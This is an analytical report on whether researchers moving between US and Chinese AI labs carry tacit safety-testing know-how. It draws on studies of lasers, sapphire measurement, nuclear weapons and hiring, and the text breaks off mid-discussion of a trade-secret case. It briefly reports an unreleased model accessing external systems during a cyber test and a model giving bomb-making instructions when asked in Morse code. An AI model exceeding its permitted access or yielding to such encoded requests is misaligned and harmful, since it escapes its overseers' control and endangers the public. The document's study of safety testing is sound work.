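# Do researchers who move between US and Chinese AI labs carry unwritten safety know-how?

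## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that build advanced AI models put some effort into finding out what dangerous things those models can do and preventing them. They publish some of what they learn, but the rest stays with their staff, partly because the companies guard it and partly because nobody has put it into words. Researchers from China do a large part of the AI research at American companies and universities, and some later take jobs in China. It is an open question whether they bring safety know-how that Chinese firms could not have got another way, and there is little direct evidence.

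If an engineer who had spent three years at a US lab testing models for dangerous capabilities joined a Chinese firm, what would she bring that her new colleagues could not have read? One such firm, TikTok's creator ByteDance, began hiring ten researchers in October 2026 for a new safety team in its AI research unit, Seed, with posts in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026).

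They could have read a good deal. She tests whether a model can, say, help somebody make a biological weapon, but a model may have an ability that it does not show at the first attempt. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by an international group of AI scientists, describes a model that reliably gave out bomb-making instructions when the request came in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. Elicitation is therefore important. It means drawing out the most a model can do during a test, so that the test does not understate the model's danger.

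Companies publish outlines of their elicitation methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded one company's framework that names several techniques: training the model further on the task in question, improving the prompts, having several AI agents work together, and connecting the model to useful tools. The paper gave the company 75 percent for justifying the thoroughness of its elicitation, but still asked for specifics, such as how much computing power goes into the extra training.

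A newcomer with that list knows what to try, but the engineer may also know when to stop, because they can tell whether a model that has failed forty times lacks the ability or was given forty bad prompts. This is a guess, though a natural one. The missing figure for computing power is a different kind of gap, since anyone who knew it could write it down.

### Tacit and codified knowledge

Tacit knowledge, or know-how, is skill that its holder can use and show but has not written down, or cannot fully write down. Codified knowledge is written in papers, code, manuals or standards, which people can use without meeting the author. The engineer's feel for an underperforming model would be tacit, while her test questions and the script that runs them are codified.

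The philosopher Michael Polanyi summarized the idea as "we can know more than we can tell", and his usual example was riding a bicycle. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that a cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride happily. He explained this in terms of attention. The rider relies on many small movements while attending to the ride as a whole. If he turns his attention to the movements themselves, he can no longer ride properly, so he never comes to know them in a way he could report.

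Polanyi thought that intellectual skills work the same way, and his medical examples are the closest to testing AI models. A textbook's list of the symptoms of a disease is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. Doctors who tap a patient's chest to learn what lies underneath must combine touch with hearing, then interpret the result alongside those of other tests. They learn to do this by practicing with a teacher.

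Polanyi argued that a teacher can pass on a skill without being able to put all of it into words. Her instructions always leave a gap, he said, and a pupil who closes it by his own effort has discovered something she was unable to say. He allowed that someone who films and studies a skilled movement can describe parts of it that the performer never could, but a learner who masters the parts must still find the knack of combining them. If he was right, some skills pass only between people who spend time together, which is roughly what the sociologist Harry Collins later found among physicists building lasers.

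The definition above is wider than Polanyi's because it includes know-how that people could write down but haven't. A busy team could pass on that kind in a long email, whereas Polanyi's kind takes months of working side by side. An internal test manual is codified knowledge, however few people may read it. An engineer who memorizes the manual and recites it to a new employer has carried a secret, and quite possibly broken the law, but she has not carried tacit knowledge. Evidence that labs keep something to themselves therefore doesn't show that it is hard to write down.

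### Labs, practices and people

Safety practice means the testing, safety training, safeguards, monitoring and release decisions a lab uses to find and limit a model's dangers. ByteDance's new safety department, for example, will cover most of these. According to TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026), its staff will write specifications of how models should behave, run safety evaluations, do alignment training (teaching a model to act as people intend), build protective systems and monitor risks. They will also work on keeping AI agents within the limits that users have authorized, and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The term doesn't include making a model better at mathematics, even where the same people do both jobs.

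A frontier lab is an organization that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI and Anthropic are American examples, and DeepSeek and ByteDance's Seed are Chinese ones. Neither being at the frontier nor being based in a particular country guarantees good safety practice. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded leading AI companies, and the three that failed were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe.

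A returnee is a researcher from China who studied or worked abroad and then took a post in China. Yang Zhilin, for example, took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. He then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, in 2023 (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*).

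A carrier is a person who takes safety practice from one lab to another by changing jobs. The imaginary engineer is a carrier if ByteDance's tests change because of her. Carriers can be of any nationality and can move between labs in any country. An American who leaves Anthropic for OpenAI may be one, and so may a tester who leaves Beijing for California.

Neither being a returnee nor having worked at a US frontier lab makes someone a carrier. Yonglong Tian, who had worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, joined the Chinese company Tencent in July 2026 and now heads its work on multimodal models (models that handle images and other media as well as text), according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026). His field is computer vision and generative models, and his new job concerns what models can do. He may well have picked up safety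 habits at OpenAI, as any employee might, but the job change alone is not evidence either way.

Commentators sometimes assume that when researchers move, their unwritten know-how transfers with them. "What moves with the researcher is tacit knowledge", Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). She was speaking of Chinese scholars in general, and her example was the ability to pick out the most useful research questions. Her claim is reasonable for scientists, but separate evidence is needed to show whether it holds for people who test AI models and for what they know about testing.

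### Four conditions

For these moves to matter to safety in the way the question supposes, four things must all be true:

1. Some safety practice is unwritten.
2. People who hold it move between US and Chinese organizations.
3. The organization that receives them uses it.
4. No other route would have delivered it.

The engineer can fall short on any of them. Her old lab may already have published everything useful she knows. She may stay in California, by choice or because visa rules, export controls or a Chinese exit ban limit where she can go. ByteDance may hire her and then put her on another project, or overrule her when a launch date is close. Or her new colleagues might soon have learned the same thing without her, from an outside tester or by trial and error.

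Because all four conditions must hold, moderate confidence in each leaves rather little confidence that all of them do. If each has a 70 percent chance and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 24 percent (0.7⁴). These numbers are only an illustration, and the conditions are surely not independent. For instance, a firm that looks for a safety tester probably intends to use her skills, and the harder a skill is to write down, the less likely it is that a paper would have conveyed it.

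ByteDance's announcement bears on whether a Chinese lab would use such a person. AsiaOne reported that the Chinese newspaper The Paper described ByteDance's Seed as the first Chinese frontier lab with a standalone safety and alignment department. On that account, a tester who went to a Chinese frontier lab before October 2026 would have had no such department to join, though she might still have found colleagues. TechNode noted that ByteDance already had a Responsible AI team, whose members are moving into the new department. Seed has promised the department computing capacity comparable to that of its frontier-model teams, but a promise in a recruitment post doesn't show that the department's work will change release decisions.

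The condition about other routes is the hardest to test, because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. Most of DeepSeek's researchers have never held a post outside China, according to Johnston and Zegart (2026) of the Hoover Institution, so at least the skill of building models can develop within the country. Companies also have formal channels for sharing information, though these are new. In March 2025 the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum wrote in its *Progress Update* that it also intends to try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership. Carriers would matter less if Chinese labs came to receive the same information through such a channel.

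Each condition needs its own evidence, so the following sections test them separately. Much of that evidence is about research talent in general, which is sometimes a poor proxy for safety know-how.

### Why the answer matters

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio. Pressure in the cooling system fell while one water gauge showed a rising level, and the operators, apparently trusting the gauge, interfered with the emergency injection of cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the event had no serious consequences. The reactor's maker and the federal regulator both investigated, and an engineer at the maker wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power might well damage the fuel. But neither the maker nor the regulator told other plants what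 operators should do in that situation.

In March 1979 a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the core suffered severe damage. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which pieced this history together, concluded that the damage would not have happened if they had left the water running. According to its overview, safety lessons in the industry were failing to reach the people who most needed them.

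Three Mile Island is a strong argument for sharing lessons outside the organization that learned them, but weak evidence that only people can carry them. The operators lacked an instruction of a sentence or two, and engineers had already written the warning down. It could have reached the operators by mail, without anyone changing jobs.

AI companies have near misses too. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cyber test, and that the company was tightening network access, permissions and the sealed environments in which models run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also halted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while staff attacked and reinforced its research environments, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in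 an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Rivals can learn from such statements that the danger is real and roughly where OpenAI looked for weaknesses. An engineer who worked through those two weeks would presumably know more detail, such as which warning signs came early and which false alarms wasted time. A Chinese lab that runs similar tests without that knowledge may have to repeat OpenAI's mistake to learn the same things.

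According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), the safety of AI systems concerns the United States wherever people develop them, because the consequences of a mistake can spread to other countries. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) wrote that technical research on frontier safety is long established in the United States and newer in China. He counted shared approaches to dangerous-capability testing among the most valuable possible results of talks between the two governments.

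Sheehan also saw that working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it. He would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and he wants negotiators to watch that balance closely. No negotiator watches it when an engineer changes jobs, and she brings whatever she knows about making models stronger along with any safety practice. Even a clear finding that people carry safety practice would therefore leave open whether their moves make the world safer.

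### Origin as a proxy

Counting such people requires some way of deciding who is from China, and most datasets on AI researchers infer it from the country of a first degree. Sheehan and Zhuang do this and call it a rough proxy. It misclassifies a woman from Shanghai who went to college in Michigan, and a Korean who went to college in Shanghai. Other researchers go by names. The study behind the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* infers ethnicity from a scientist's name and counts as a returnee anyone with a Chinese name whose affiliation shifts from overseas to China. By that rule a physicist born in Singapore can "return" to a country where she has never lived. (That study covers elite journals in the natural sciences, and does not measure AI safety work at all.)

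The answer depends on whether the researchers who move have ever tested a model for dangerous capabilities, and even a perfect record of birthplaces would not show that.

Origin also doesn't show where a person's loyalty lies. Sheehan and Zhuang report that US prosecutors have brought a series of prominent cases against Chinese researchers, that many of these cases collapsed on further investigation, and that many Chinese researchers who stayed in the United States described a cloud of suspicion over their work. People move for pay, for family, for a better post, or because a visa ran out. In this report, a carrier is someone who took what they knew about safety to their next job, as people in every technical field routinely do. The word doesn't imply theft or service to a government.

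## The case that people carry safety practice that papers leave out

The case that researchers carry unwritten safety know-how rests on research from other fields. Sociologists have followed physicists and weapons designers as they tried to repeat another laboratory's work, and economists have measured what companies and universities gain when they hire. None of this research concerns AI safety, so the case depends heavily on how well the findings apply there.

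### Skills that documents failed to pass on

Early in 1970, a Canadian defense laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got past about half of that. The TEA laser, as physicists called it, was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built one before could put together the simplest version in a few days. To learn how others built it, the sociologist Harry Collins conducted interviews at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and at five North American ones that had helped bring the technique to Britain (Collins 1974, *The TEA Set*).

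Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, including internal reports, though several had tried. One British group outside his sample built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser. Of the twelve such links Collins drew, four involved somebody working at the other laboratory for a time, for instance as a student or visiting fellow, and the other eight relied on visits and phone calls. Personal contact seems to have been necessary, but most of it did not require anyone to move.

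The contact also had to be with someone who had built a laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed.

Secrecy was part of the trouble. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Openness would not have solved everything, though, because the builders did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminum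 banister rail. Both lasers worked well.

Collins admitted that he had picked a field that suited his argument unusually well. It was new, so few people had learned its skills as students, and much of the skill was visible in objects that visitors could see. He also acknowledged that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help. One British and one French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version.

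Collins's later study of sapphire is closer to AI testing, because the skill involved was measurement. Physicists wanted sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors and needed to know its quality factor, or Q, a measure of how slowly a crystal's vibrations die away. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million at room temperature. According to Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 no one outside Moscow got above about 50 million.

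In 1998 some of the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks, hanging it in 20 different ways, but the highest Q they measured was about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he replied that he had checked the Moscow notebooks and the crystal was not as good as he had said. They still believed him, because they had watched him work. In June 1999, after another week with him in their laboratory, they measured a Q above 100 million. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford, on an American-grown crystal and with no Russian present, as we would expect of someone who had carried the skill there.

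Some of what the Glasgow group learned from Checkhov was easy to describe once they had seen it. He hung the crystal on a very short thread of fine Chinese silk, and he saved time by pumping out less air for trial runs. Other things were harder to describe, such as how much grease the thread needed. A book by the Moscow group mentioned pork fat, and Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear, but nobody could say what the right amount was. The leader of the Glasgow group thought the main lesson was patience. His team used to accept a value once several runs agreed on it, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed a number.

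Personal contact was not the only way to reproduce the result. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had done so independently, using tungsten wire. Collins also thought that authors could write down part of what Glasgow had learned by stating how many runs their first success took and how many they still needed for a new sample. That would have warned Glasgow not to stop so early, though it would not have settled the question of the grease.

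Nuclear weapons test the argument on a much larger scale. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined the knowledge that goes into designing them in a 1995 article, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996). The physicists who planned the first atomic bomb expected design to be the easy part. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, guessed that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had taken for granted.

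MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. By the 1980s designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they said that a new colleague took five years to become useful. One had tried to write down what designers know in a classified textbook and failed. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that this testimony may be self-serving, because the designers' occupation was under threat and some of their statements were part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear tests.

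The record of countries that tried to copy a nuclear bomb is harder to dismiss. Soviet scientists had a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but none of them had worked at Los Alamos. They needed four years, slightly longer than the original project, and their leader said they had to do all the same calculations and experiments again. Some of that time went into building an atomic industry, which know-how could not have supplied. US officials have said that China gave Pakistan a proven design, which Pakistan apparently still needed several years to master.

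Still, every foreign program known to have tested a bomb seems to have succeeded on the first attempt. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that this counts against a strong version of their view. People who had never met an experienced designer could re-create the skill, given enough time and money.

### What people brought with them

Britain's experience suggests that documents were not the whole problem. More than twenty members of its wartime mission, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped to write a manual from memory. Yet Britain took five years to build its bomb and did not do much better than the Soviet Union. This was partly because it was short of money for producing plutonium and other parts of the government were slow to release skilled staff. But the veterans' knowledge was also incomplete. Each had seen only part of the work, and they knew what the finished bomb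 looked like better than they knew how to make it. For example, none of them could make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it.

A single engineer may not be able to transplant a lab's safety practice, because AI labs divide their work. A tester who has spent three years on biological risks may not know how her colleagues debate whether to release a model or how they monitor it afterward.

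Economists have looked for the effects of hiring in much larger samples, mostly of patents. A patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, so economists can check whether a company draws more on a rival's inventions after hiring the rival's engineers. Almeida and Kogut (1999) reported that knowledge stayed more local in regions where people often moved between nearby firms. Oettl and Agrawal (2008), who studied inventors moving across borders, cited that work as evidence that knowledge travels partly through social relationships.

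In *Learning-by-hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) came closer to the case of AI researchers by following engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. These engineers built on their former employers' ideas more often than colleagues who had never worked there. Using negative binomial regression, a method for analyzing counts, they found that whether a move was more likely to transfer knowledge depended partly on the hiring firm, so the same engineer might have much more influence at one company than at another.

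Knowledge can also flow back to the old employer. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* reports that semiconductor firms which lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that had hired them. An American lab that loses a tester to a lab in Beijing might likewise learn something from her new colleagues, if both companies and both governments allow her to discuss work with her former ones.

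Patents are an odd measure of tacit knowledge, though, because they are public documents. An engineer who cites her old employer's patents has shown that she knows which published ideas are worth using. That knowledge helps the company that hired her, but the citations don't show that she brought a skill nobody had written down, or that anyone else at the company learned it from her.

Studies of universities address that last point more directly. A study with almost the same title, *Learning by hiring*, followed 94 American chemical engineering departments and examined how new arrivals affected the research of scientists already there. New arrivals helped recent recruits more than long-serving staff, and departments whose members often worked together gained more. If AI labs are similar, a researcher who brings safety know-how would have more influence on a team of recent recruits who work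 closely together than on a team of long-serving members who work alone.

The largest body of evidence about China comes from a working paper by Shihang Ru and colleagues, which the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions summarized. They examined more than 600,000 papers from 2003 to 2022 in selective chemistry, physics, life science and general science journals. To separate the effect of returnees from that of foreign contacts in general, they looked at scientists who already had coauthors abroad before first writing a paper with a returnee. A citation-based measure of these scientists' quality rose by about 8 percent in the year of that first joint paper, and by about 15 percent three years later.

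More surprisingly, scientists who never wrote with a returnee also seem to have gained. At a typical institution, one additional returnee was associated with a rise of about 17 percent in the same measure among local scientists who had worked with neither returnees nor foreign coauthors. Ru and colleagues accounted for how strong the institution already was, but returnees may also choose places that are about to improve, so the 17 percent is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the gains among scientists who worked with returnees. The gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics and were weak or absent in the life sciences. Ru and colleagues suspect that some research environments make better use of returnees than others, but they did not test this.

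The center suggests that returnees may bring specialized expertise, familiarity with how elite journals work, and access to international networks. Only the expertise would be of much help to a company testing whether its model can help somebody make a pathogen. A rise in citations could come from any of the three, so the study shows that returnees benefit the people around them, but not that unwritten skill is the reason.

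### From sapphire to safety tests

The argument about AI safety extends from these fields. It begins with the claim that testing a model for dangerous abilities is a craft, and the sapphire study offers a close parallel. The physicist and the tester are both looking for the highest value they can get, and nearly every mistake they make lowers the reading. A crystal can lose energy through the thread, the clamp or the grease, and a model can fall short because the prompt was poor, it lacked a tool or it ran out of time. In both cases, someone has to decide when the number won't go any higher, and the Glasgow group used to decide that too early.

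The next claim is that published accounts leave out some of this craft for the same reasons Collins found among the laser builders, who kept some details secret and didn't know which others mattered. AI companies probably compete harder than British physics departments did, and they have another reason for secrecy, since a full account of how to draw out a dangerous ability might help someone who wants to use it. Finding out how much they leave out requires evidence about AI labs, because the laser study can't show this.

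If both claims hold, a team that has only read the papers must rediscover what they leave out, and someone who has run the tests could save it time. The laser study suggests that only someone who has run the tests could help in this way. A manager who signed off on the results, or a researcher on a neighboring team who had read the internal manual, would resemble the people in that study who had all the details but could not teach anyone to build a laser. That leaves far fewer possible carriers, because most AI researchers who change jobs have presumably never tested a model for dangerous abilities.

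Finally, the newcomer's colleagues have to learn from her. The evidence for this is the weakest, because it concerns citations and patents, and a company can hire someone for prestige or for other talents. Still, it would be strange if colleagues could learn chemistry from a returnee but not testing.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* uses the nuclear comparison for a different purpose, to examine how a rival might acquire powerful AI. It draws lessons from the atomic spies and suggests that spies may be able to convey engineering or tacit knowledge about AI. It also concludes that spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb, although the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years anyway. Whether a rival would also learn to test the AI properly is a separate question, since a spy trying to find out how to build a stronger model might not try to find out how to test it.

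### When a bad test looks like a good result

Collins chose to study lasers partly because physicists can see whether a laser works, so he could easily tell whether a laboratory had acquired the skill to build one. In safety testing, by contrast, a model's failure at a task looks the same whether the model lacks the ability or the testers failed to elicit it.

Poor elicitation can easily hide a dangerous ability. Suppose, for illustration, that a model completes a dangerous task one time in five when a skilled tester sets it up, but only one time in a hundred with clumsy prompts. In 40 attempts, the skilled tester is almost certain to see it succeed, since the chance of 40 straight failures is 0.8⁴⁰, or about 1 in 7,500. A tester using clumsy prompts has about a two in three chance of seeing only failures (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). She will then truthfully report that the model failed all 40 attempts,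 and readers may well find that reassuring.

The Glasgow physicists could have made the same mistake. As Collins points out, errors in measuring Q tend to make the reading too low, and a low reading looks like a property of the crystal. But the physicists had two protections that safety testers often lack. Low readings disappointed them, so they had a reason to keep trying, and they knew from Moscow's published figure that a much higher one was possible. A low score on a test for dangerous abilities is good news for a company with a launch date, and if the model is new, nobody has a higher score to compare it with.

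Weapons designers could check their predictions by exploding a bomb and measuring the yield. They counted a prediction as pretty good if the result came within 25 percent of it. Even then, one designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi, several different models could fit the same result, and some of them might be quite wrong in other circumstances. But the designers could at least find out when a prediction was wrong. AI testers have to rely on judgment because nobody can check a test for biological weapons skills against the real event.

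This makes personal guidance matter more in safety testing than it did in laser building. Someone building a laser without a teacher can see that it doesn't work and keep swapping parts until it does, learning slowly along the way. A tester whose model scored zero because her prompts were poor can't tell from the score that the prompts were at fault, and she could repeat the mistake for years. Someone like Checkhov, who has seen how far a score can rise after most people would have stopped, can tell her that she has more testing to do.

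It also makes a lab less likely to notice that it needs the guidance. Glasgow sought out the Russians because it knew it was failing. A lab whose model has passed every test has no obvious reason to look for a better tester, or to listen to one it hired for something else. That tester may have to begin by telling her new colleagues that a test they have already finished was too weak, perhaps a week before launch. So the skill could be most valuable in the labs least inclined to adopt it. If Chinese or American labs don't complain of missing know-how, that is therefore poor evidence that they have it.

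The people who taught others to build lasers had working lasers to prove that they knew how. It is less clear what would prove that a safety tester is good at her job. If she spent three years running tests that found nothing, she may have learned a skill, or she may have learned habits that nobody had cause to question, and moving those habits to Beijing would not make anyone safer.

A test that finds no dangerous ability may mean that the model lacks one or that the tester failed to bring it out, but a tester who gets the model to do something dangerous shows that it can. A lab could therefore check whether a new recruit had brought anything useful by giving her a model that its own team had already passed. If she found an ability the team had missed, the lab would learn something about both the model and its tests, though it would know little more than before if she found nothing.

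The difference between lasers and safety tests also matters less for some kinds of safety practice. A safeguard meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests is more like a laser, because anyone who gets around it shows that it doesn't work. A lab can keep attacking its own safeguards and repairing them. Outsiders will attack some of them unasked, as with the model that gave out bomb-making instructions in Morse code, but the lab then learns of the failure only after release. If researchers who carry know-how between labs matter anywhere, it is probably in testing for abilities that a model has not yet shown, where a lab could be wrong for a long time without finding out.

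## The case that moving researchers carry little safety practice

Even if safety testing is a craft, job changes may not spread it. Testers may not be among the people who move, their skill may depend on the organization around them, or they may keep quiet for fear of breaking the law. A Chinese lab may also have easier ways to learn what they know than hiring them.

### What firms hire for

Chinese AI companies hire experienced researchers mainly to learn how to build better models. According to *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article about the scramble for AI talent on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, they are paying for "recipes". A recipe includes the model's size, the mix of its training data, and the tricks that matter. Researchers learn these things from failed experiments, and the computing for one complete experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan or more. Someone who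 knows which experiments to skip can be worth an enormous salary. One headhunter estimated that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model.

This supports the idea that unwritten know-how travels with people, but the article's examples all concern what models can do. Zhou Chang left Alibaba for ByteDance in 2024 and quickly helped it make a breakthrough in multimodal models. ByteDance later built its video generator, Seedance, on that breakthrough. Another researcher left Zhipu for Moonshot AI and worked on training models to write code as agents, which was Zhipu's specialty.

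Recruitment between Chinese companies follows the same pattern. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed in a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). About 30 of them went to Tencent to strengthen its AI infrastructure, data engineering and visual computing. Because these moves all took place within China, they show which skills Chinese firms want but not whom they hire from America. If the firms want the same skills when they recruit from OpenAI or Google, they will mostly pass over engineers who test whether models can help make biological weapons.

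A researcher with safety know-how may also not want to move, especially to a lab without a safety department. If a firm hired her to make training cheaper, her new managers would ask her about training costs rather than safety.

However, people who build models also pick up the habits of the lab where they work. A researcher at a lab that tests models before release has seen launches held until the results came in, and may have had to fix a model after a bad result. Some have done safety work themselves, because engineers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests with much the same methods they use to teach it to follow instructions.

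A senior person's habits could also spread widely. Wu Yonghui, who now leads Seed, was a vice president of research at Google DeepMind and worked on its Gemini models. He would have known what a safety department does long before Seed set one up, but that doesn't show that his years at Google influenced the decision to create it.

This reply is more convincing about expectations than about skills. The laser builders in Collins's study could not learn from people who had never built a laser. Similarly, a researcher who used to wait for test results may not know how to tell a thorough test from a weak one. She could still persuade her new employer to hire someone who does, which might help more than trying to run the tests herself.

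### What one person leaves behind

Suppose a Chinese firm does hire the tester. At her old lab she may have had computing power set aside for her tests, software that ran thousands of attempts overnight, and a biologist who could say whether an answer was dangerous. When she found a problem, a review board could delay the launch. She can't take any of this with her, and some of it isn't knowledge, such as the board's power to delay a launch, which exists only where a company's leaders have granted it.

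The researcher's new colleagues must also be able to learn from her. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued that a firm's "absorptive capacity", its ability to recognize the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially, depends largely on what the firm already knows. They cited an experiment that found a similar effect in individuals. Students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they already understood many of the concepts.

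A firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees' abilities, because outside information also has to spread within the firm. Cohen and Levinthal described "gatekeepers" who follow outside developments and translate them for everyone else, but a gatekeeper is of limited use if the others lack the background to understand the translation. The only safety tester at a firm would face this problem. Her colleagues might not understand why 40 failed attempts prove little if they had never considered that a test could understate a model's abilities.

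Cohen and Levinthal thought a firm could only partly acquire this capacity by hiring. Important parts of it are often specific to one firm and "cannot be bought and quickly integrated", because a newcomer does not know the firm's routines, needs and outside contacts. Much of that knowledge is tacit, and people gain it only by working there. So the tester brings tacit knowledge with her but lacks the tacit knowledge of the new firm that she needs to use it.

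They also described a trap they called lockout. A firm that neglects a fast-moving field early on may miss signs that the field matters and keep neglecting it, which makes catching up more expensive. A firm needs some absorptive capacity already to see what it is worth. Firms with little of it tend to look for new methods only after they have failed at something. This is a particular problem for safety testing, because a weak test can look like a success.

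Cohen and Levinthal wrote about commercial innovation. Their own statistical tests were about what makes firms spend on research, so their view of hiring rests mostly on other people's findings. A large study of Wall Street measured more directly what happens when skilled people change firms.

Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 through 1996. They counted analysts as stars if *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked them among the best in the industry during those years. Of the analysts who changed banks, 46 percent did poorly in the following year. Performance fell by about 20 percent on average and had not recovered five years later.

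When analysts changed banks, most stayed in the New York area, covered the same industries and served the same clients, so a drop in their results probably came from the change of employer. One who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information from a company, which his old assistant would have done in under an hour. Yet 85 percent of the people Groysberg and colleagues interviewed on Wall Street had believed that an analyst's performance did not depend on the bank.

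The drop was largest for analysts who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one. That move is the closest match to a tester leaving a well-equipped lab for one with no safety tools. Analysts who moved between similar banks recovered after two years. *Can They Take It With Them?*, another study of star analysts, found no significant decline among those who moved with teammates or joined a firm with better capabilities.

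This finding may apply less to safety testers. The magazine's rankings came from investors, who judged analysts partly on service and accessibility, so a bank's sales staff and reputation probably affected an analyst's score. A safety tester has no such clients. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* also drew on research about American football to argue that the nature of a job sometimes decides whether a star can repeat a performance elsewhere. In safety work, reading a model's failed answers and writing a better prompt is probably among the easier skills to take to a new lab, while deciding whether to release the model is surely among the hardest. Groysberg and colleagues warned against generalizing too far from one profession.

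Their study also focused on how well the stars themselves performed, whereas a researcher who carries safety know-how matters because of what her colleagues learn. They did report, however, that a star's arrival often hurt the rest of the group for several years, partly because colleagues resented the newcomer's pay and withheld information. The chemical engineering departments in the previous section fared better, perhaps because universities don't usually pay a new professor several times what the others earn. Chinese AI companies sometimes do offer raises on that scale. 华尔街见闻 reported that one researcher tripled a salary of 1 million yuan by changing employers.

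The best objection to the organizational argument is that a company can hire someone to build the organization. According to 华尔街见闻, Tencent has put star researchers from Silicon Valley directly in charge of teams, and job candidates now ask whether a company's leaders have worked inside a real large-model organization and know how one should run. That knowledge could include safety. Someone who has sat on a review board knows which questions it asked and how late a test result could arrive and still be considered. She could also bring two or three colleagues, which seems to have protected the analysts.

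The strength of the organizational argument therefore depends on the job. It is persuasive for a single tester in a lab with no safety team, but much less so for the head of a department with staff and a computing budget. With its new safety department, ByteDance may have moved some way from the first situation toward the second. But even a department head can only recommend giving a review board the power to stop a launch.

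### The law and the Linwei Ding case

A tester who leaves a US lab usually remains bound by a duty of confidentiality, and the details that would help her new colleagues most may be the ones her old employer considers secret. These could include the prompts that finally worked, how much computing the lab used for each test, and the dangerous abilities its first tests missed. A cautious tester would offer only general advice, much of which her colleagues could already have read. Researchers from China have particular reason to be cautious because the US has prosecuted Chinese scientists.

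Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019, is the best-known recent example in AI. Prosecutors said he began stealing files three years later, while a Chinese technology startup was courting him. He took thousands of pages of confidential information. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the indictment concerned chip blueprints and other information about the hardware and software that let Google's data centers train large AI models.

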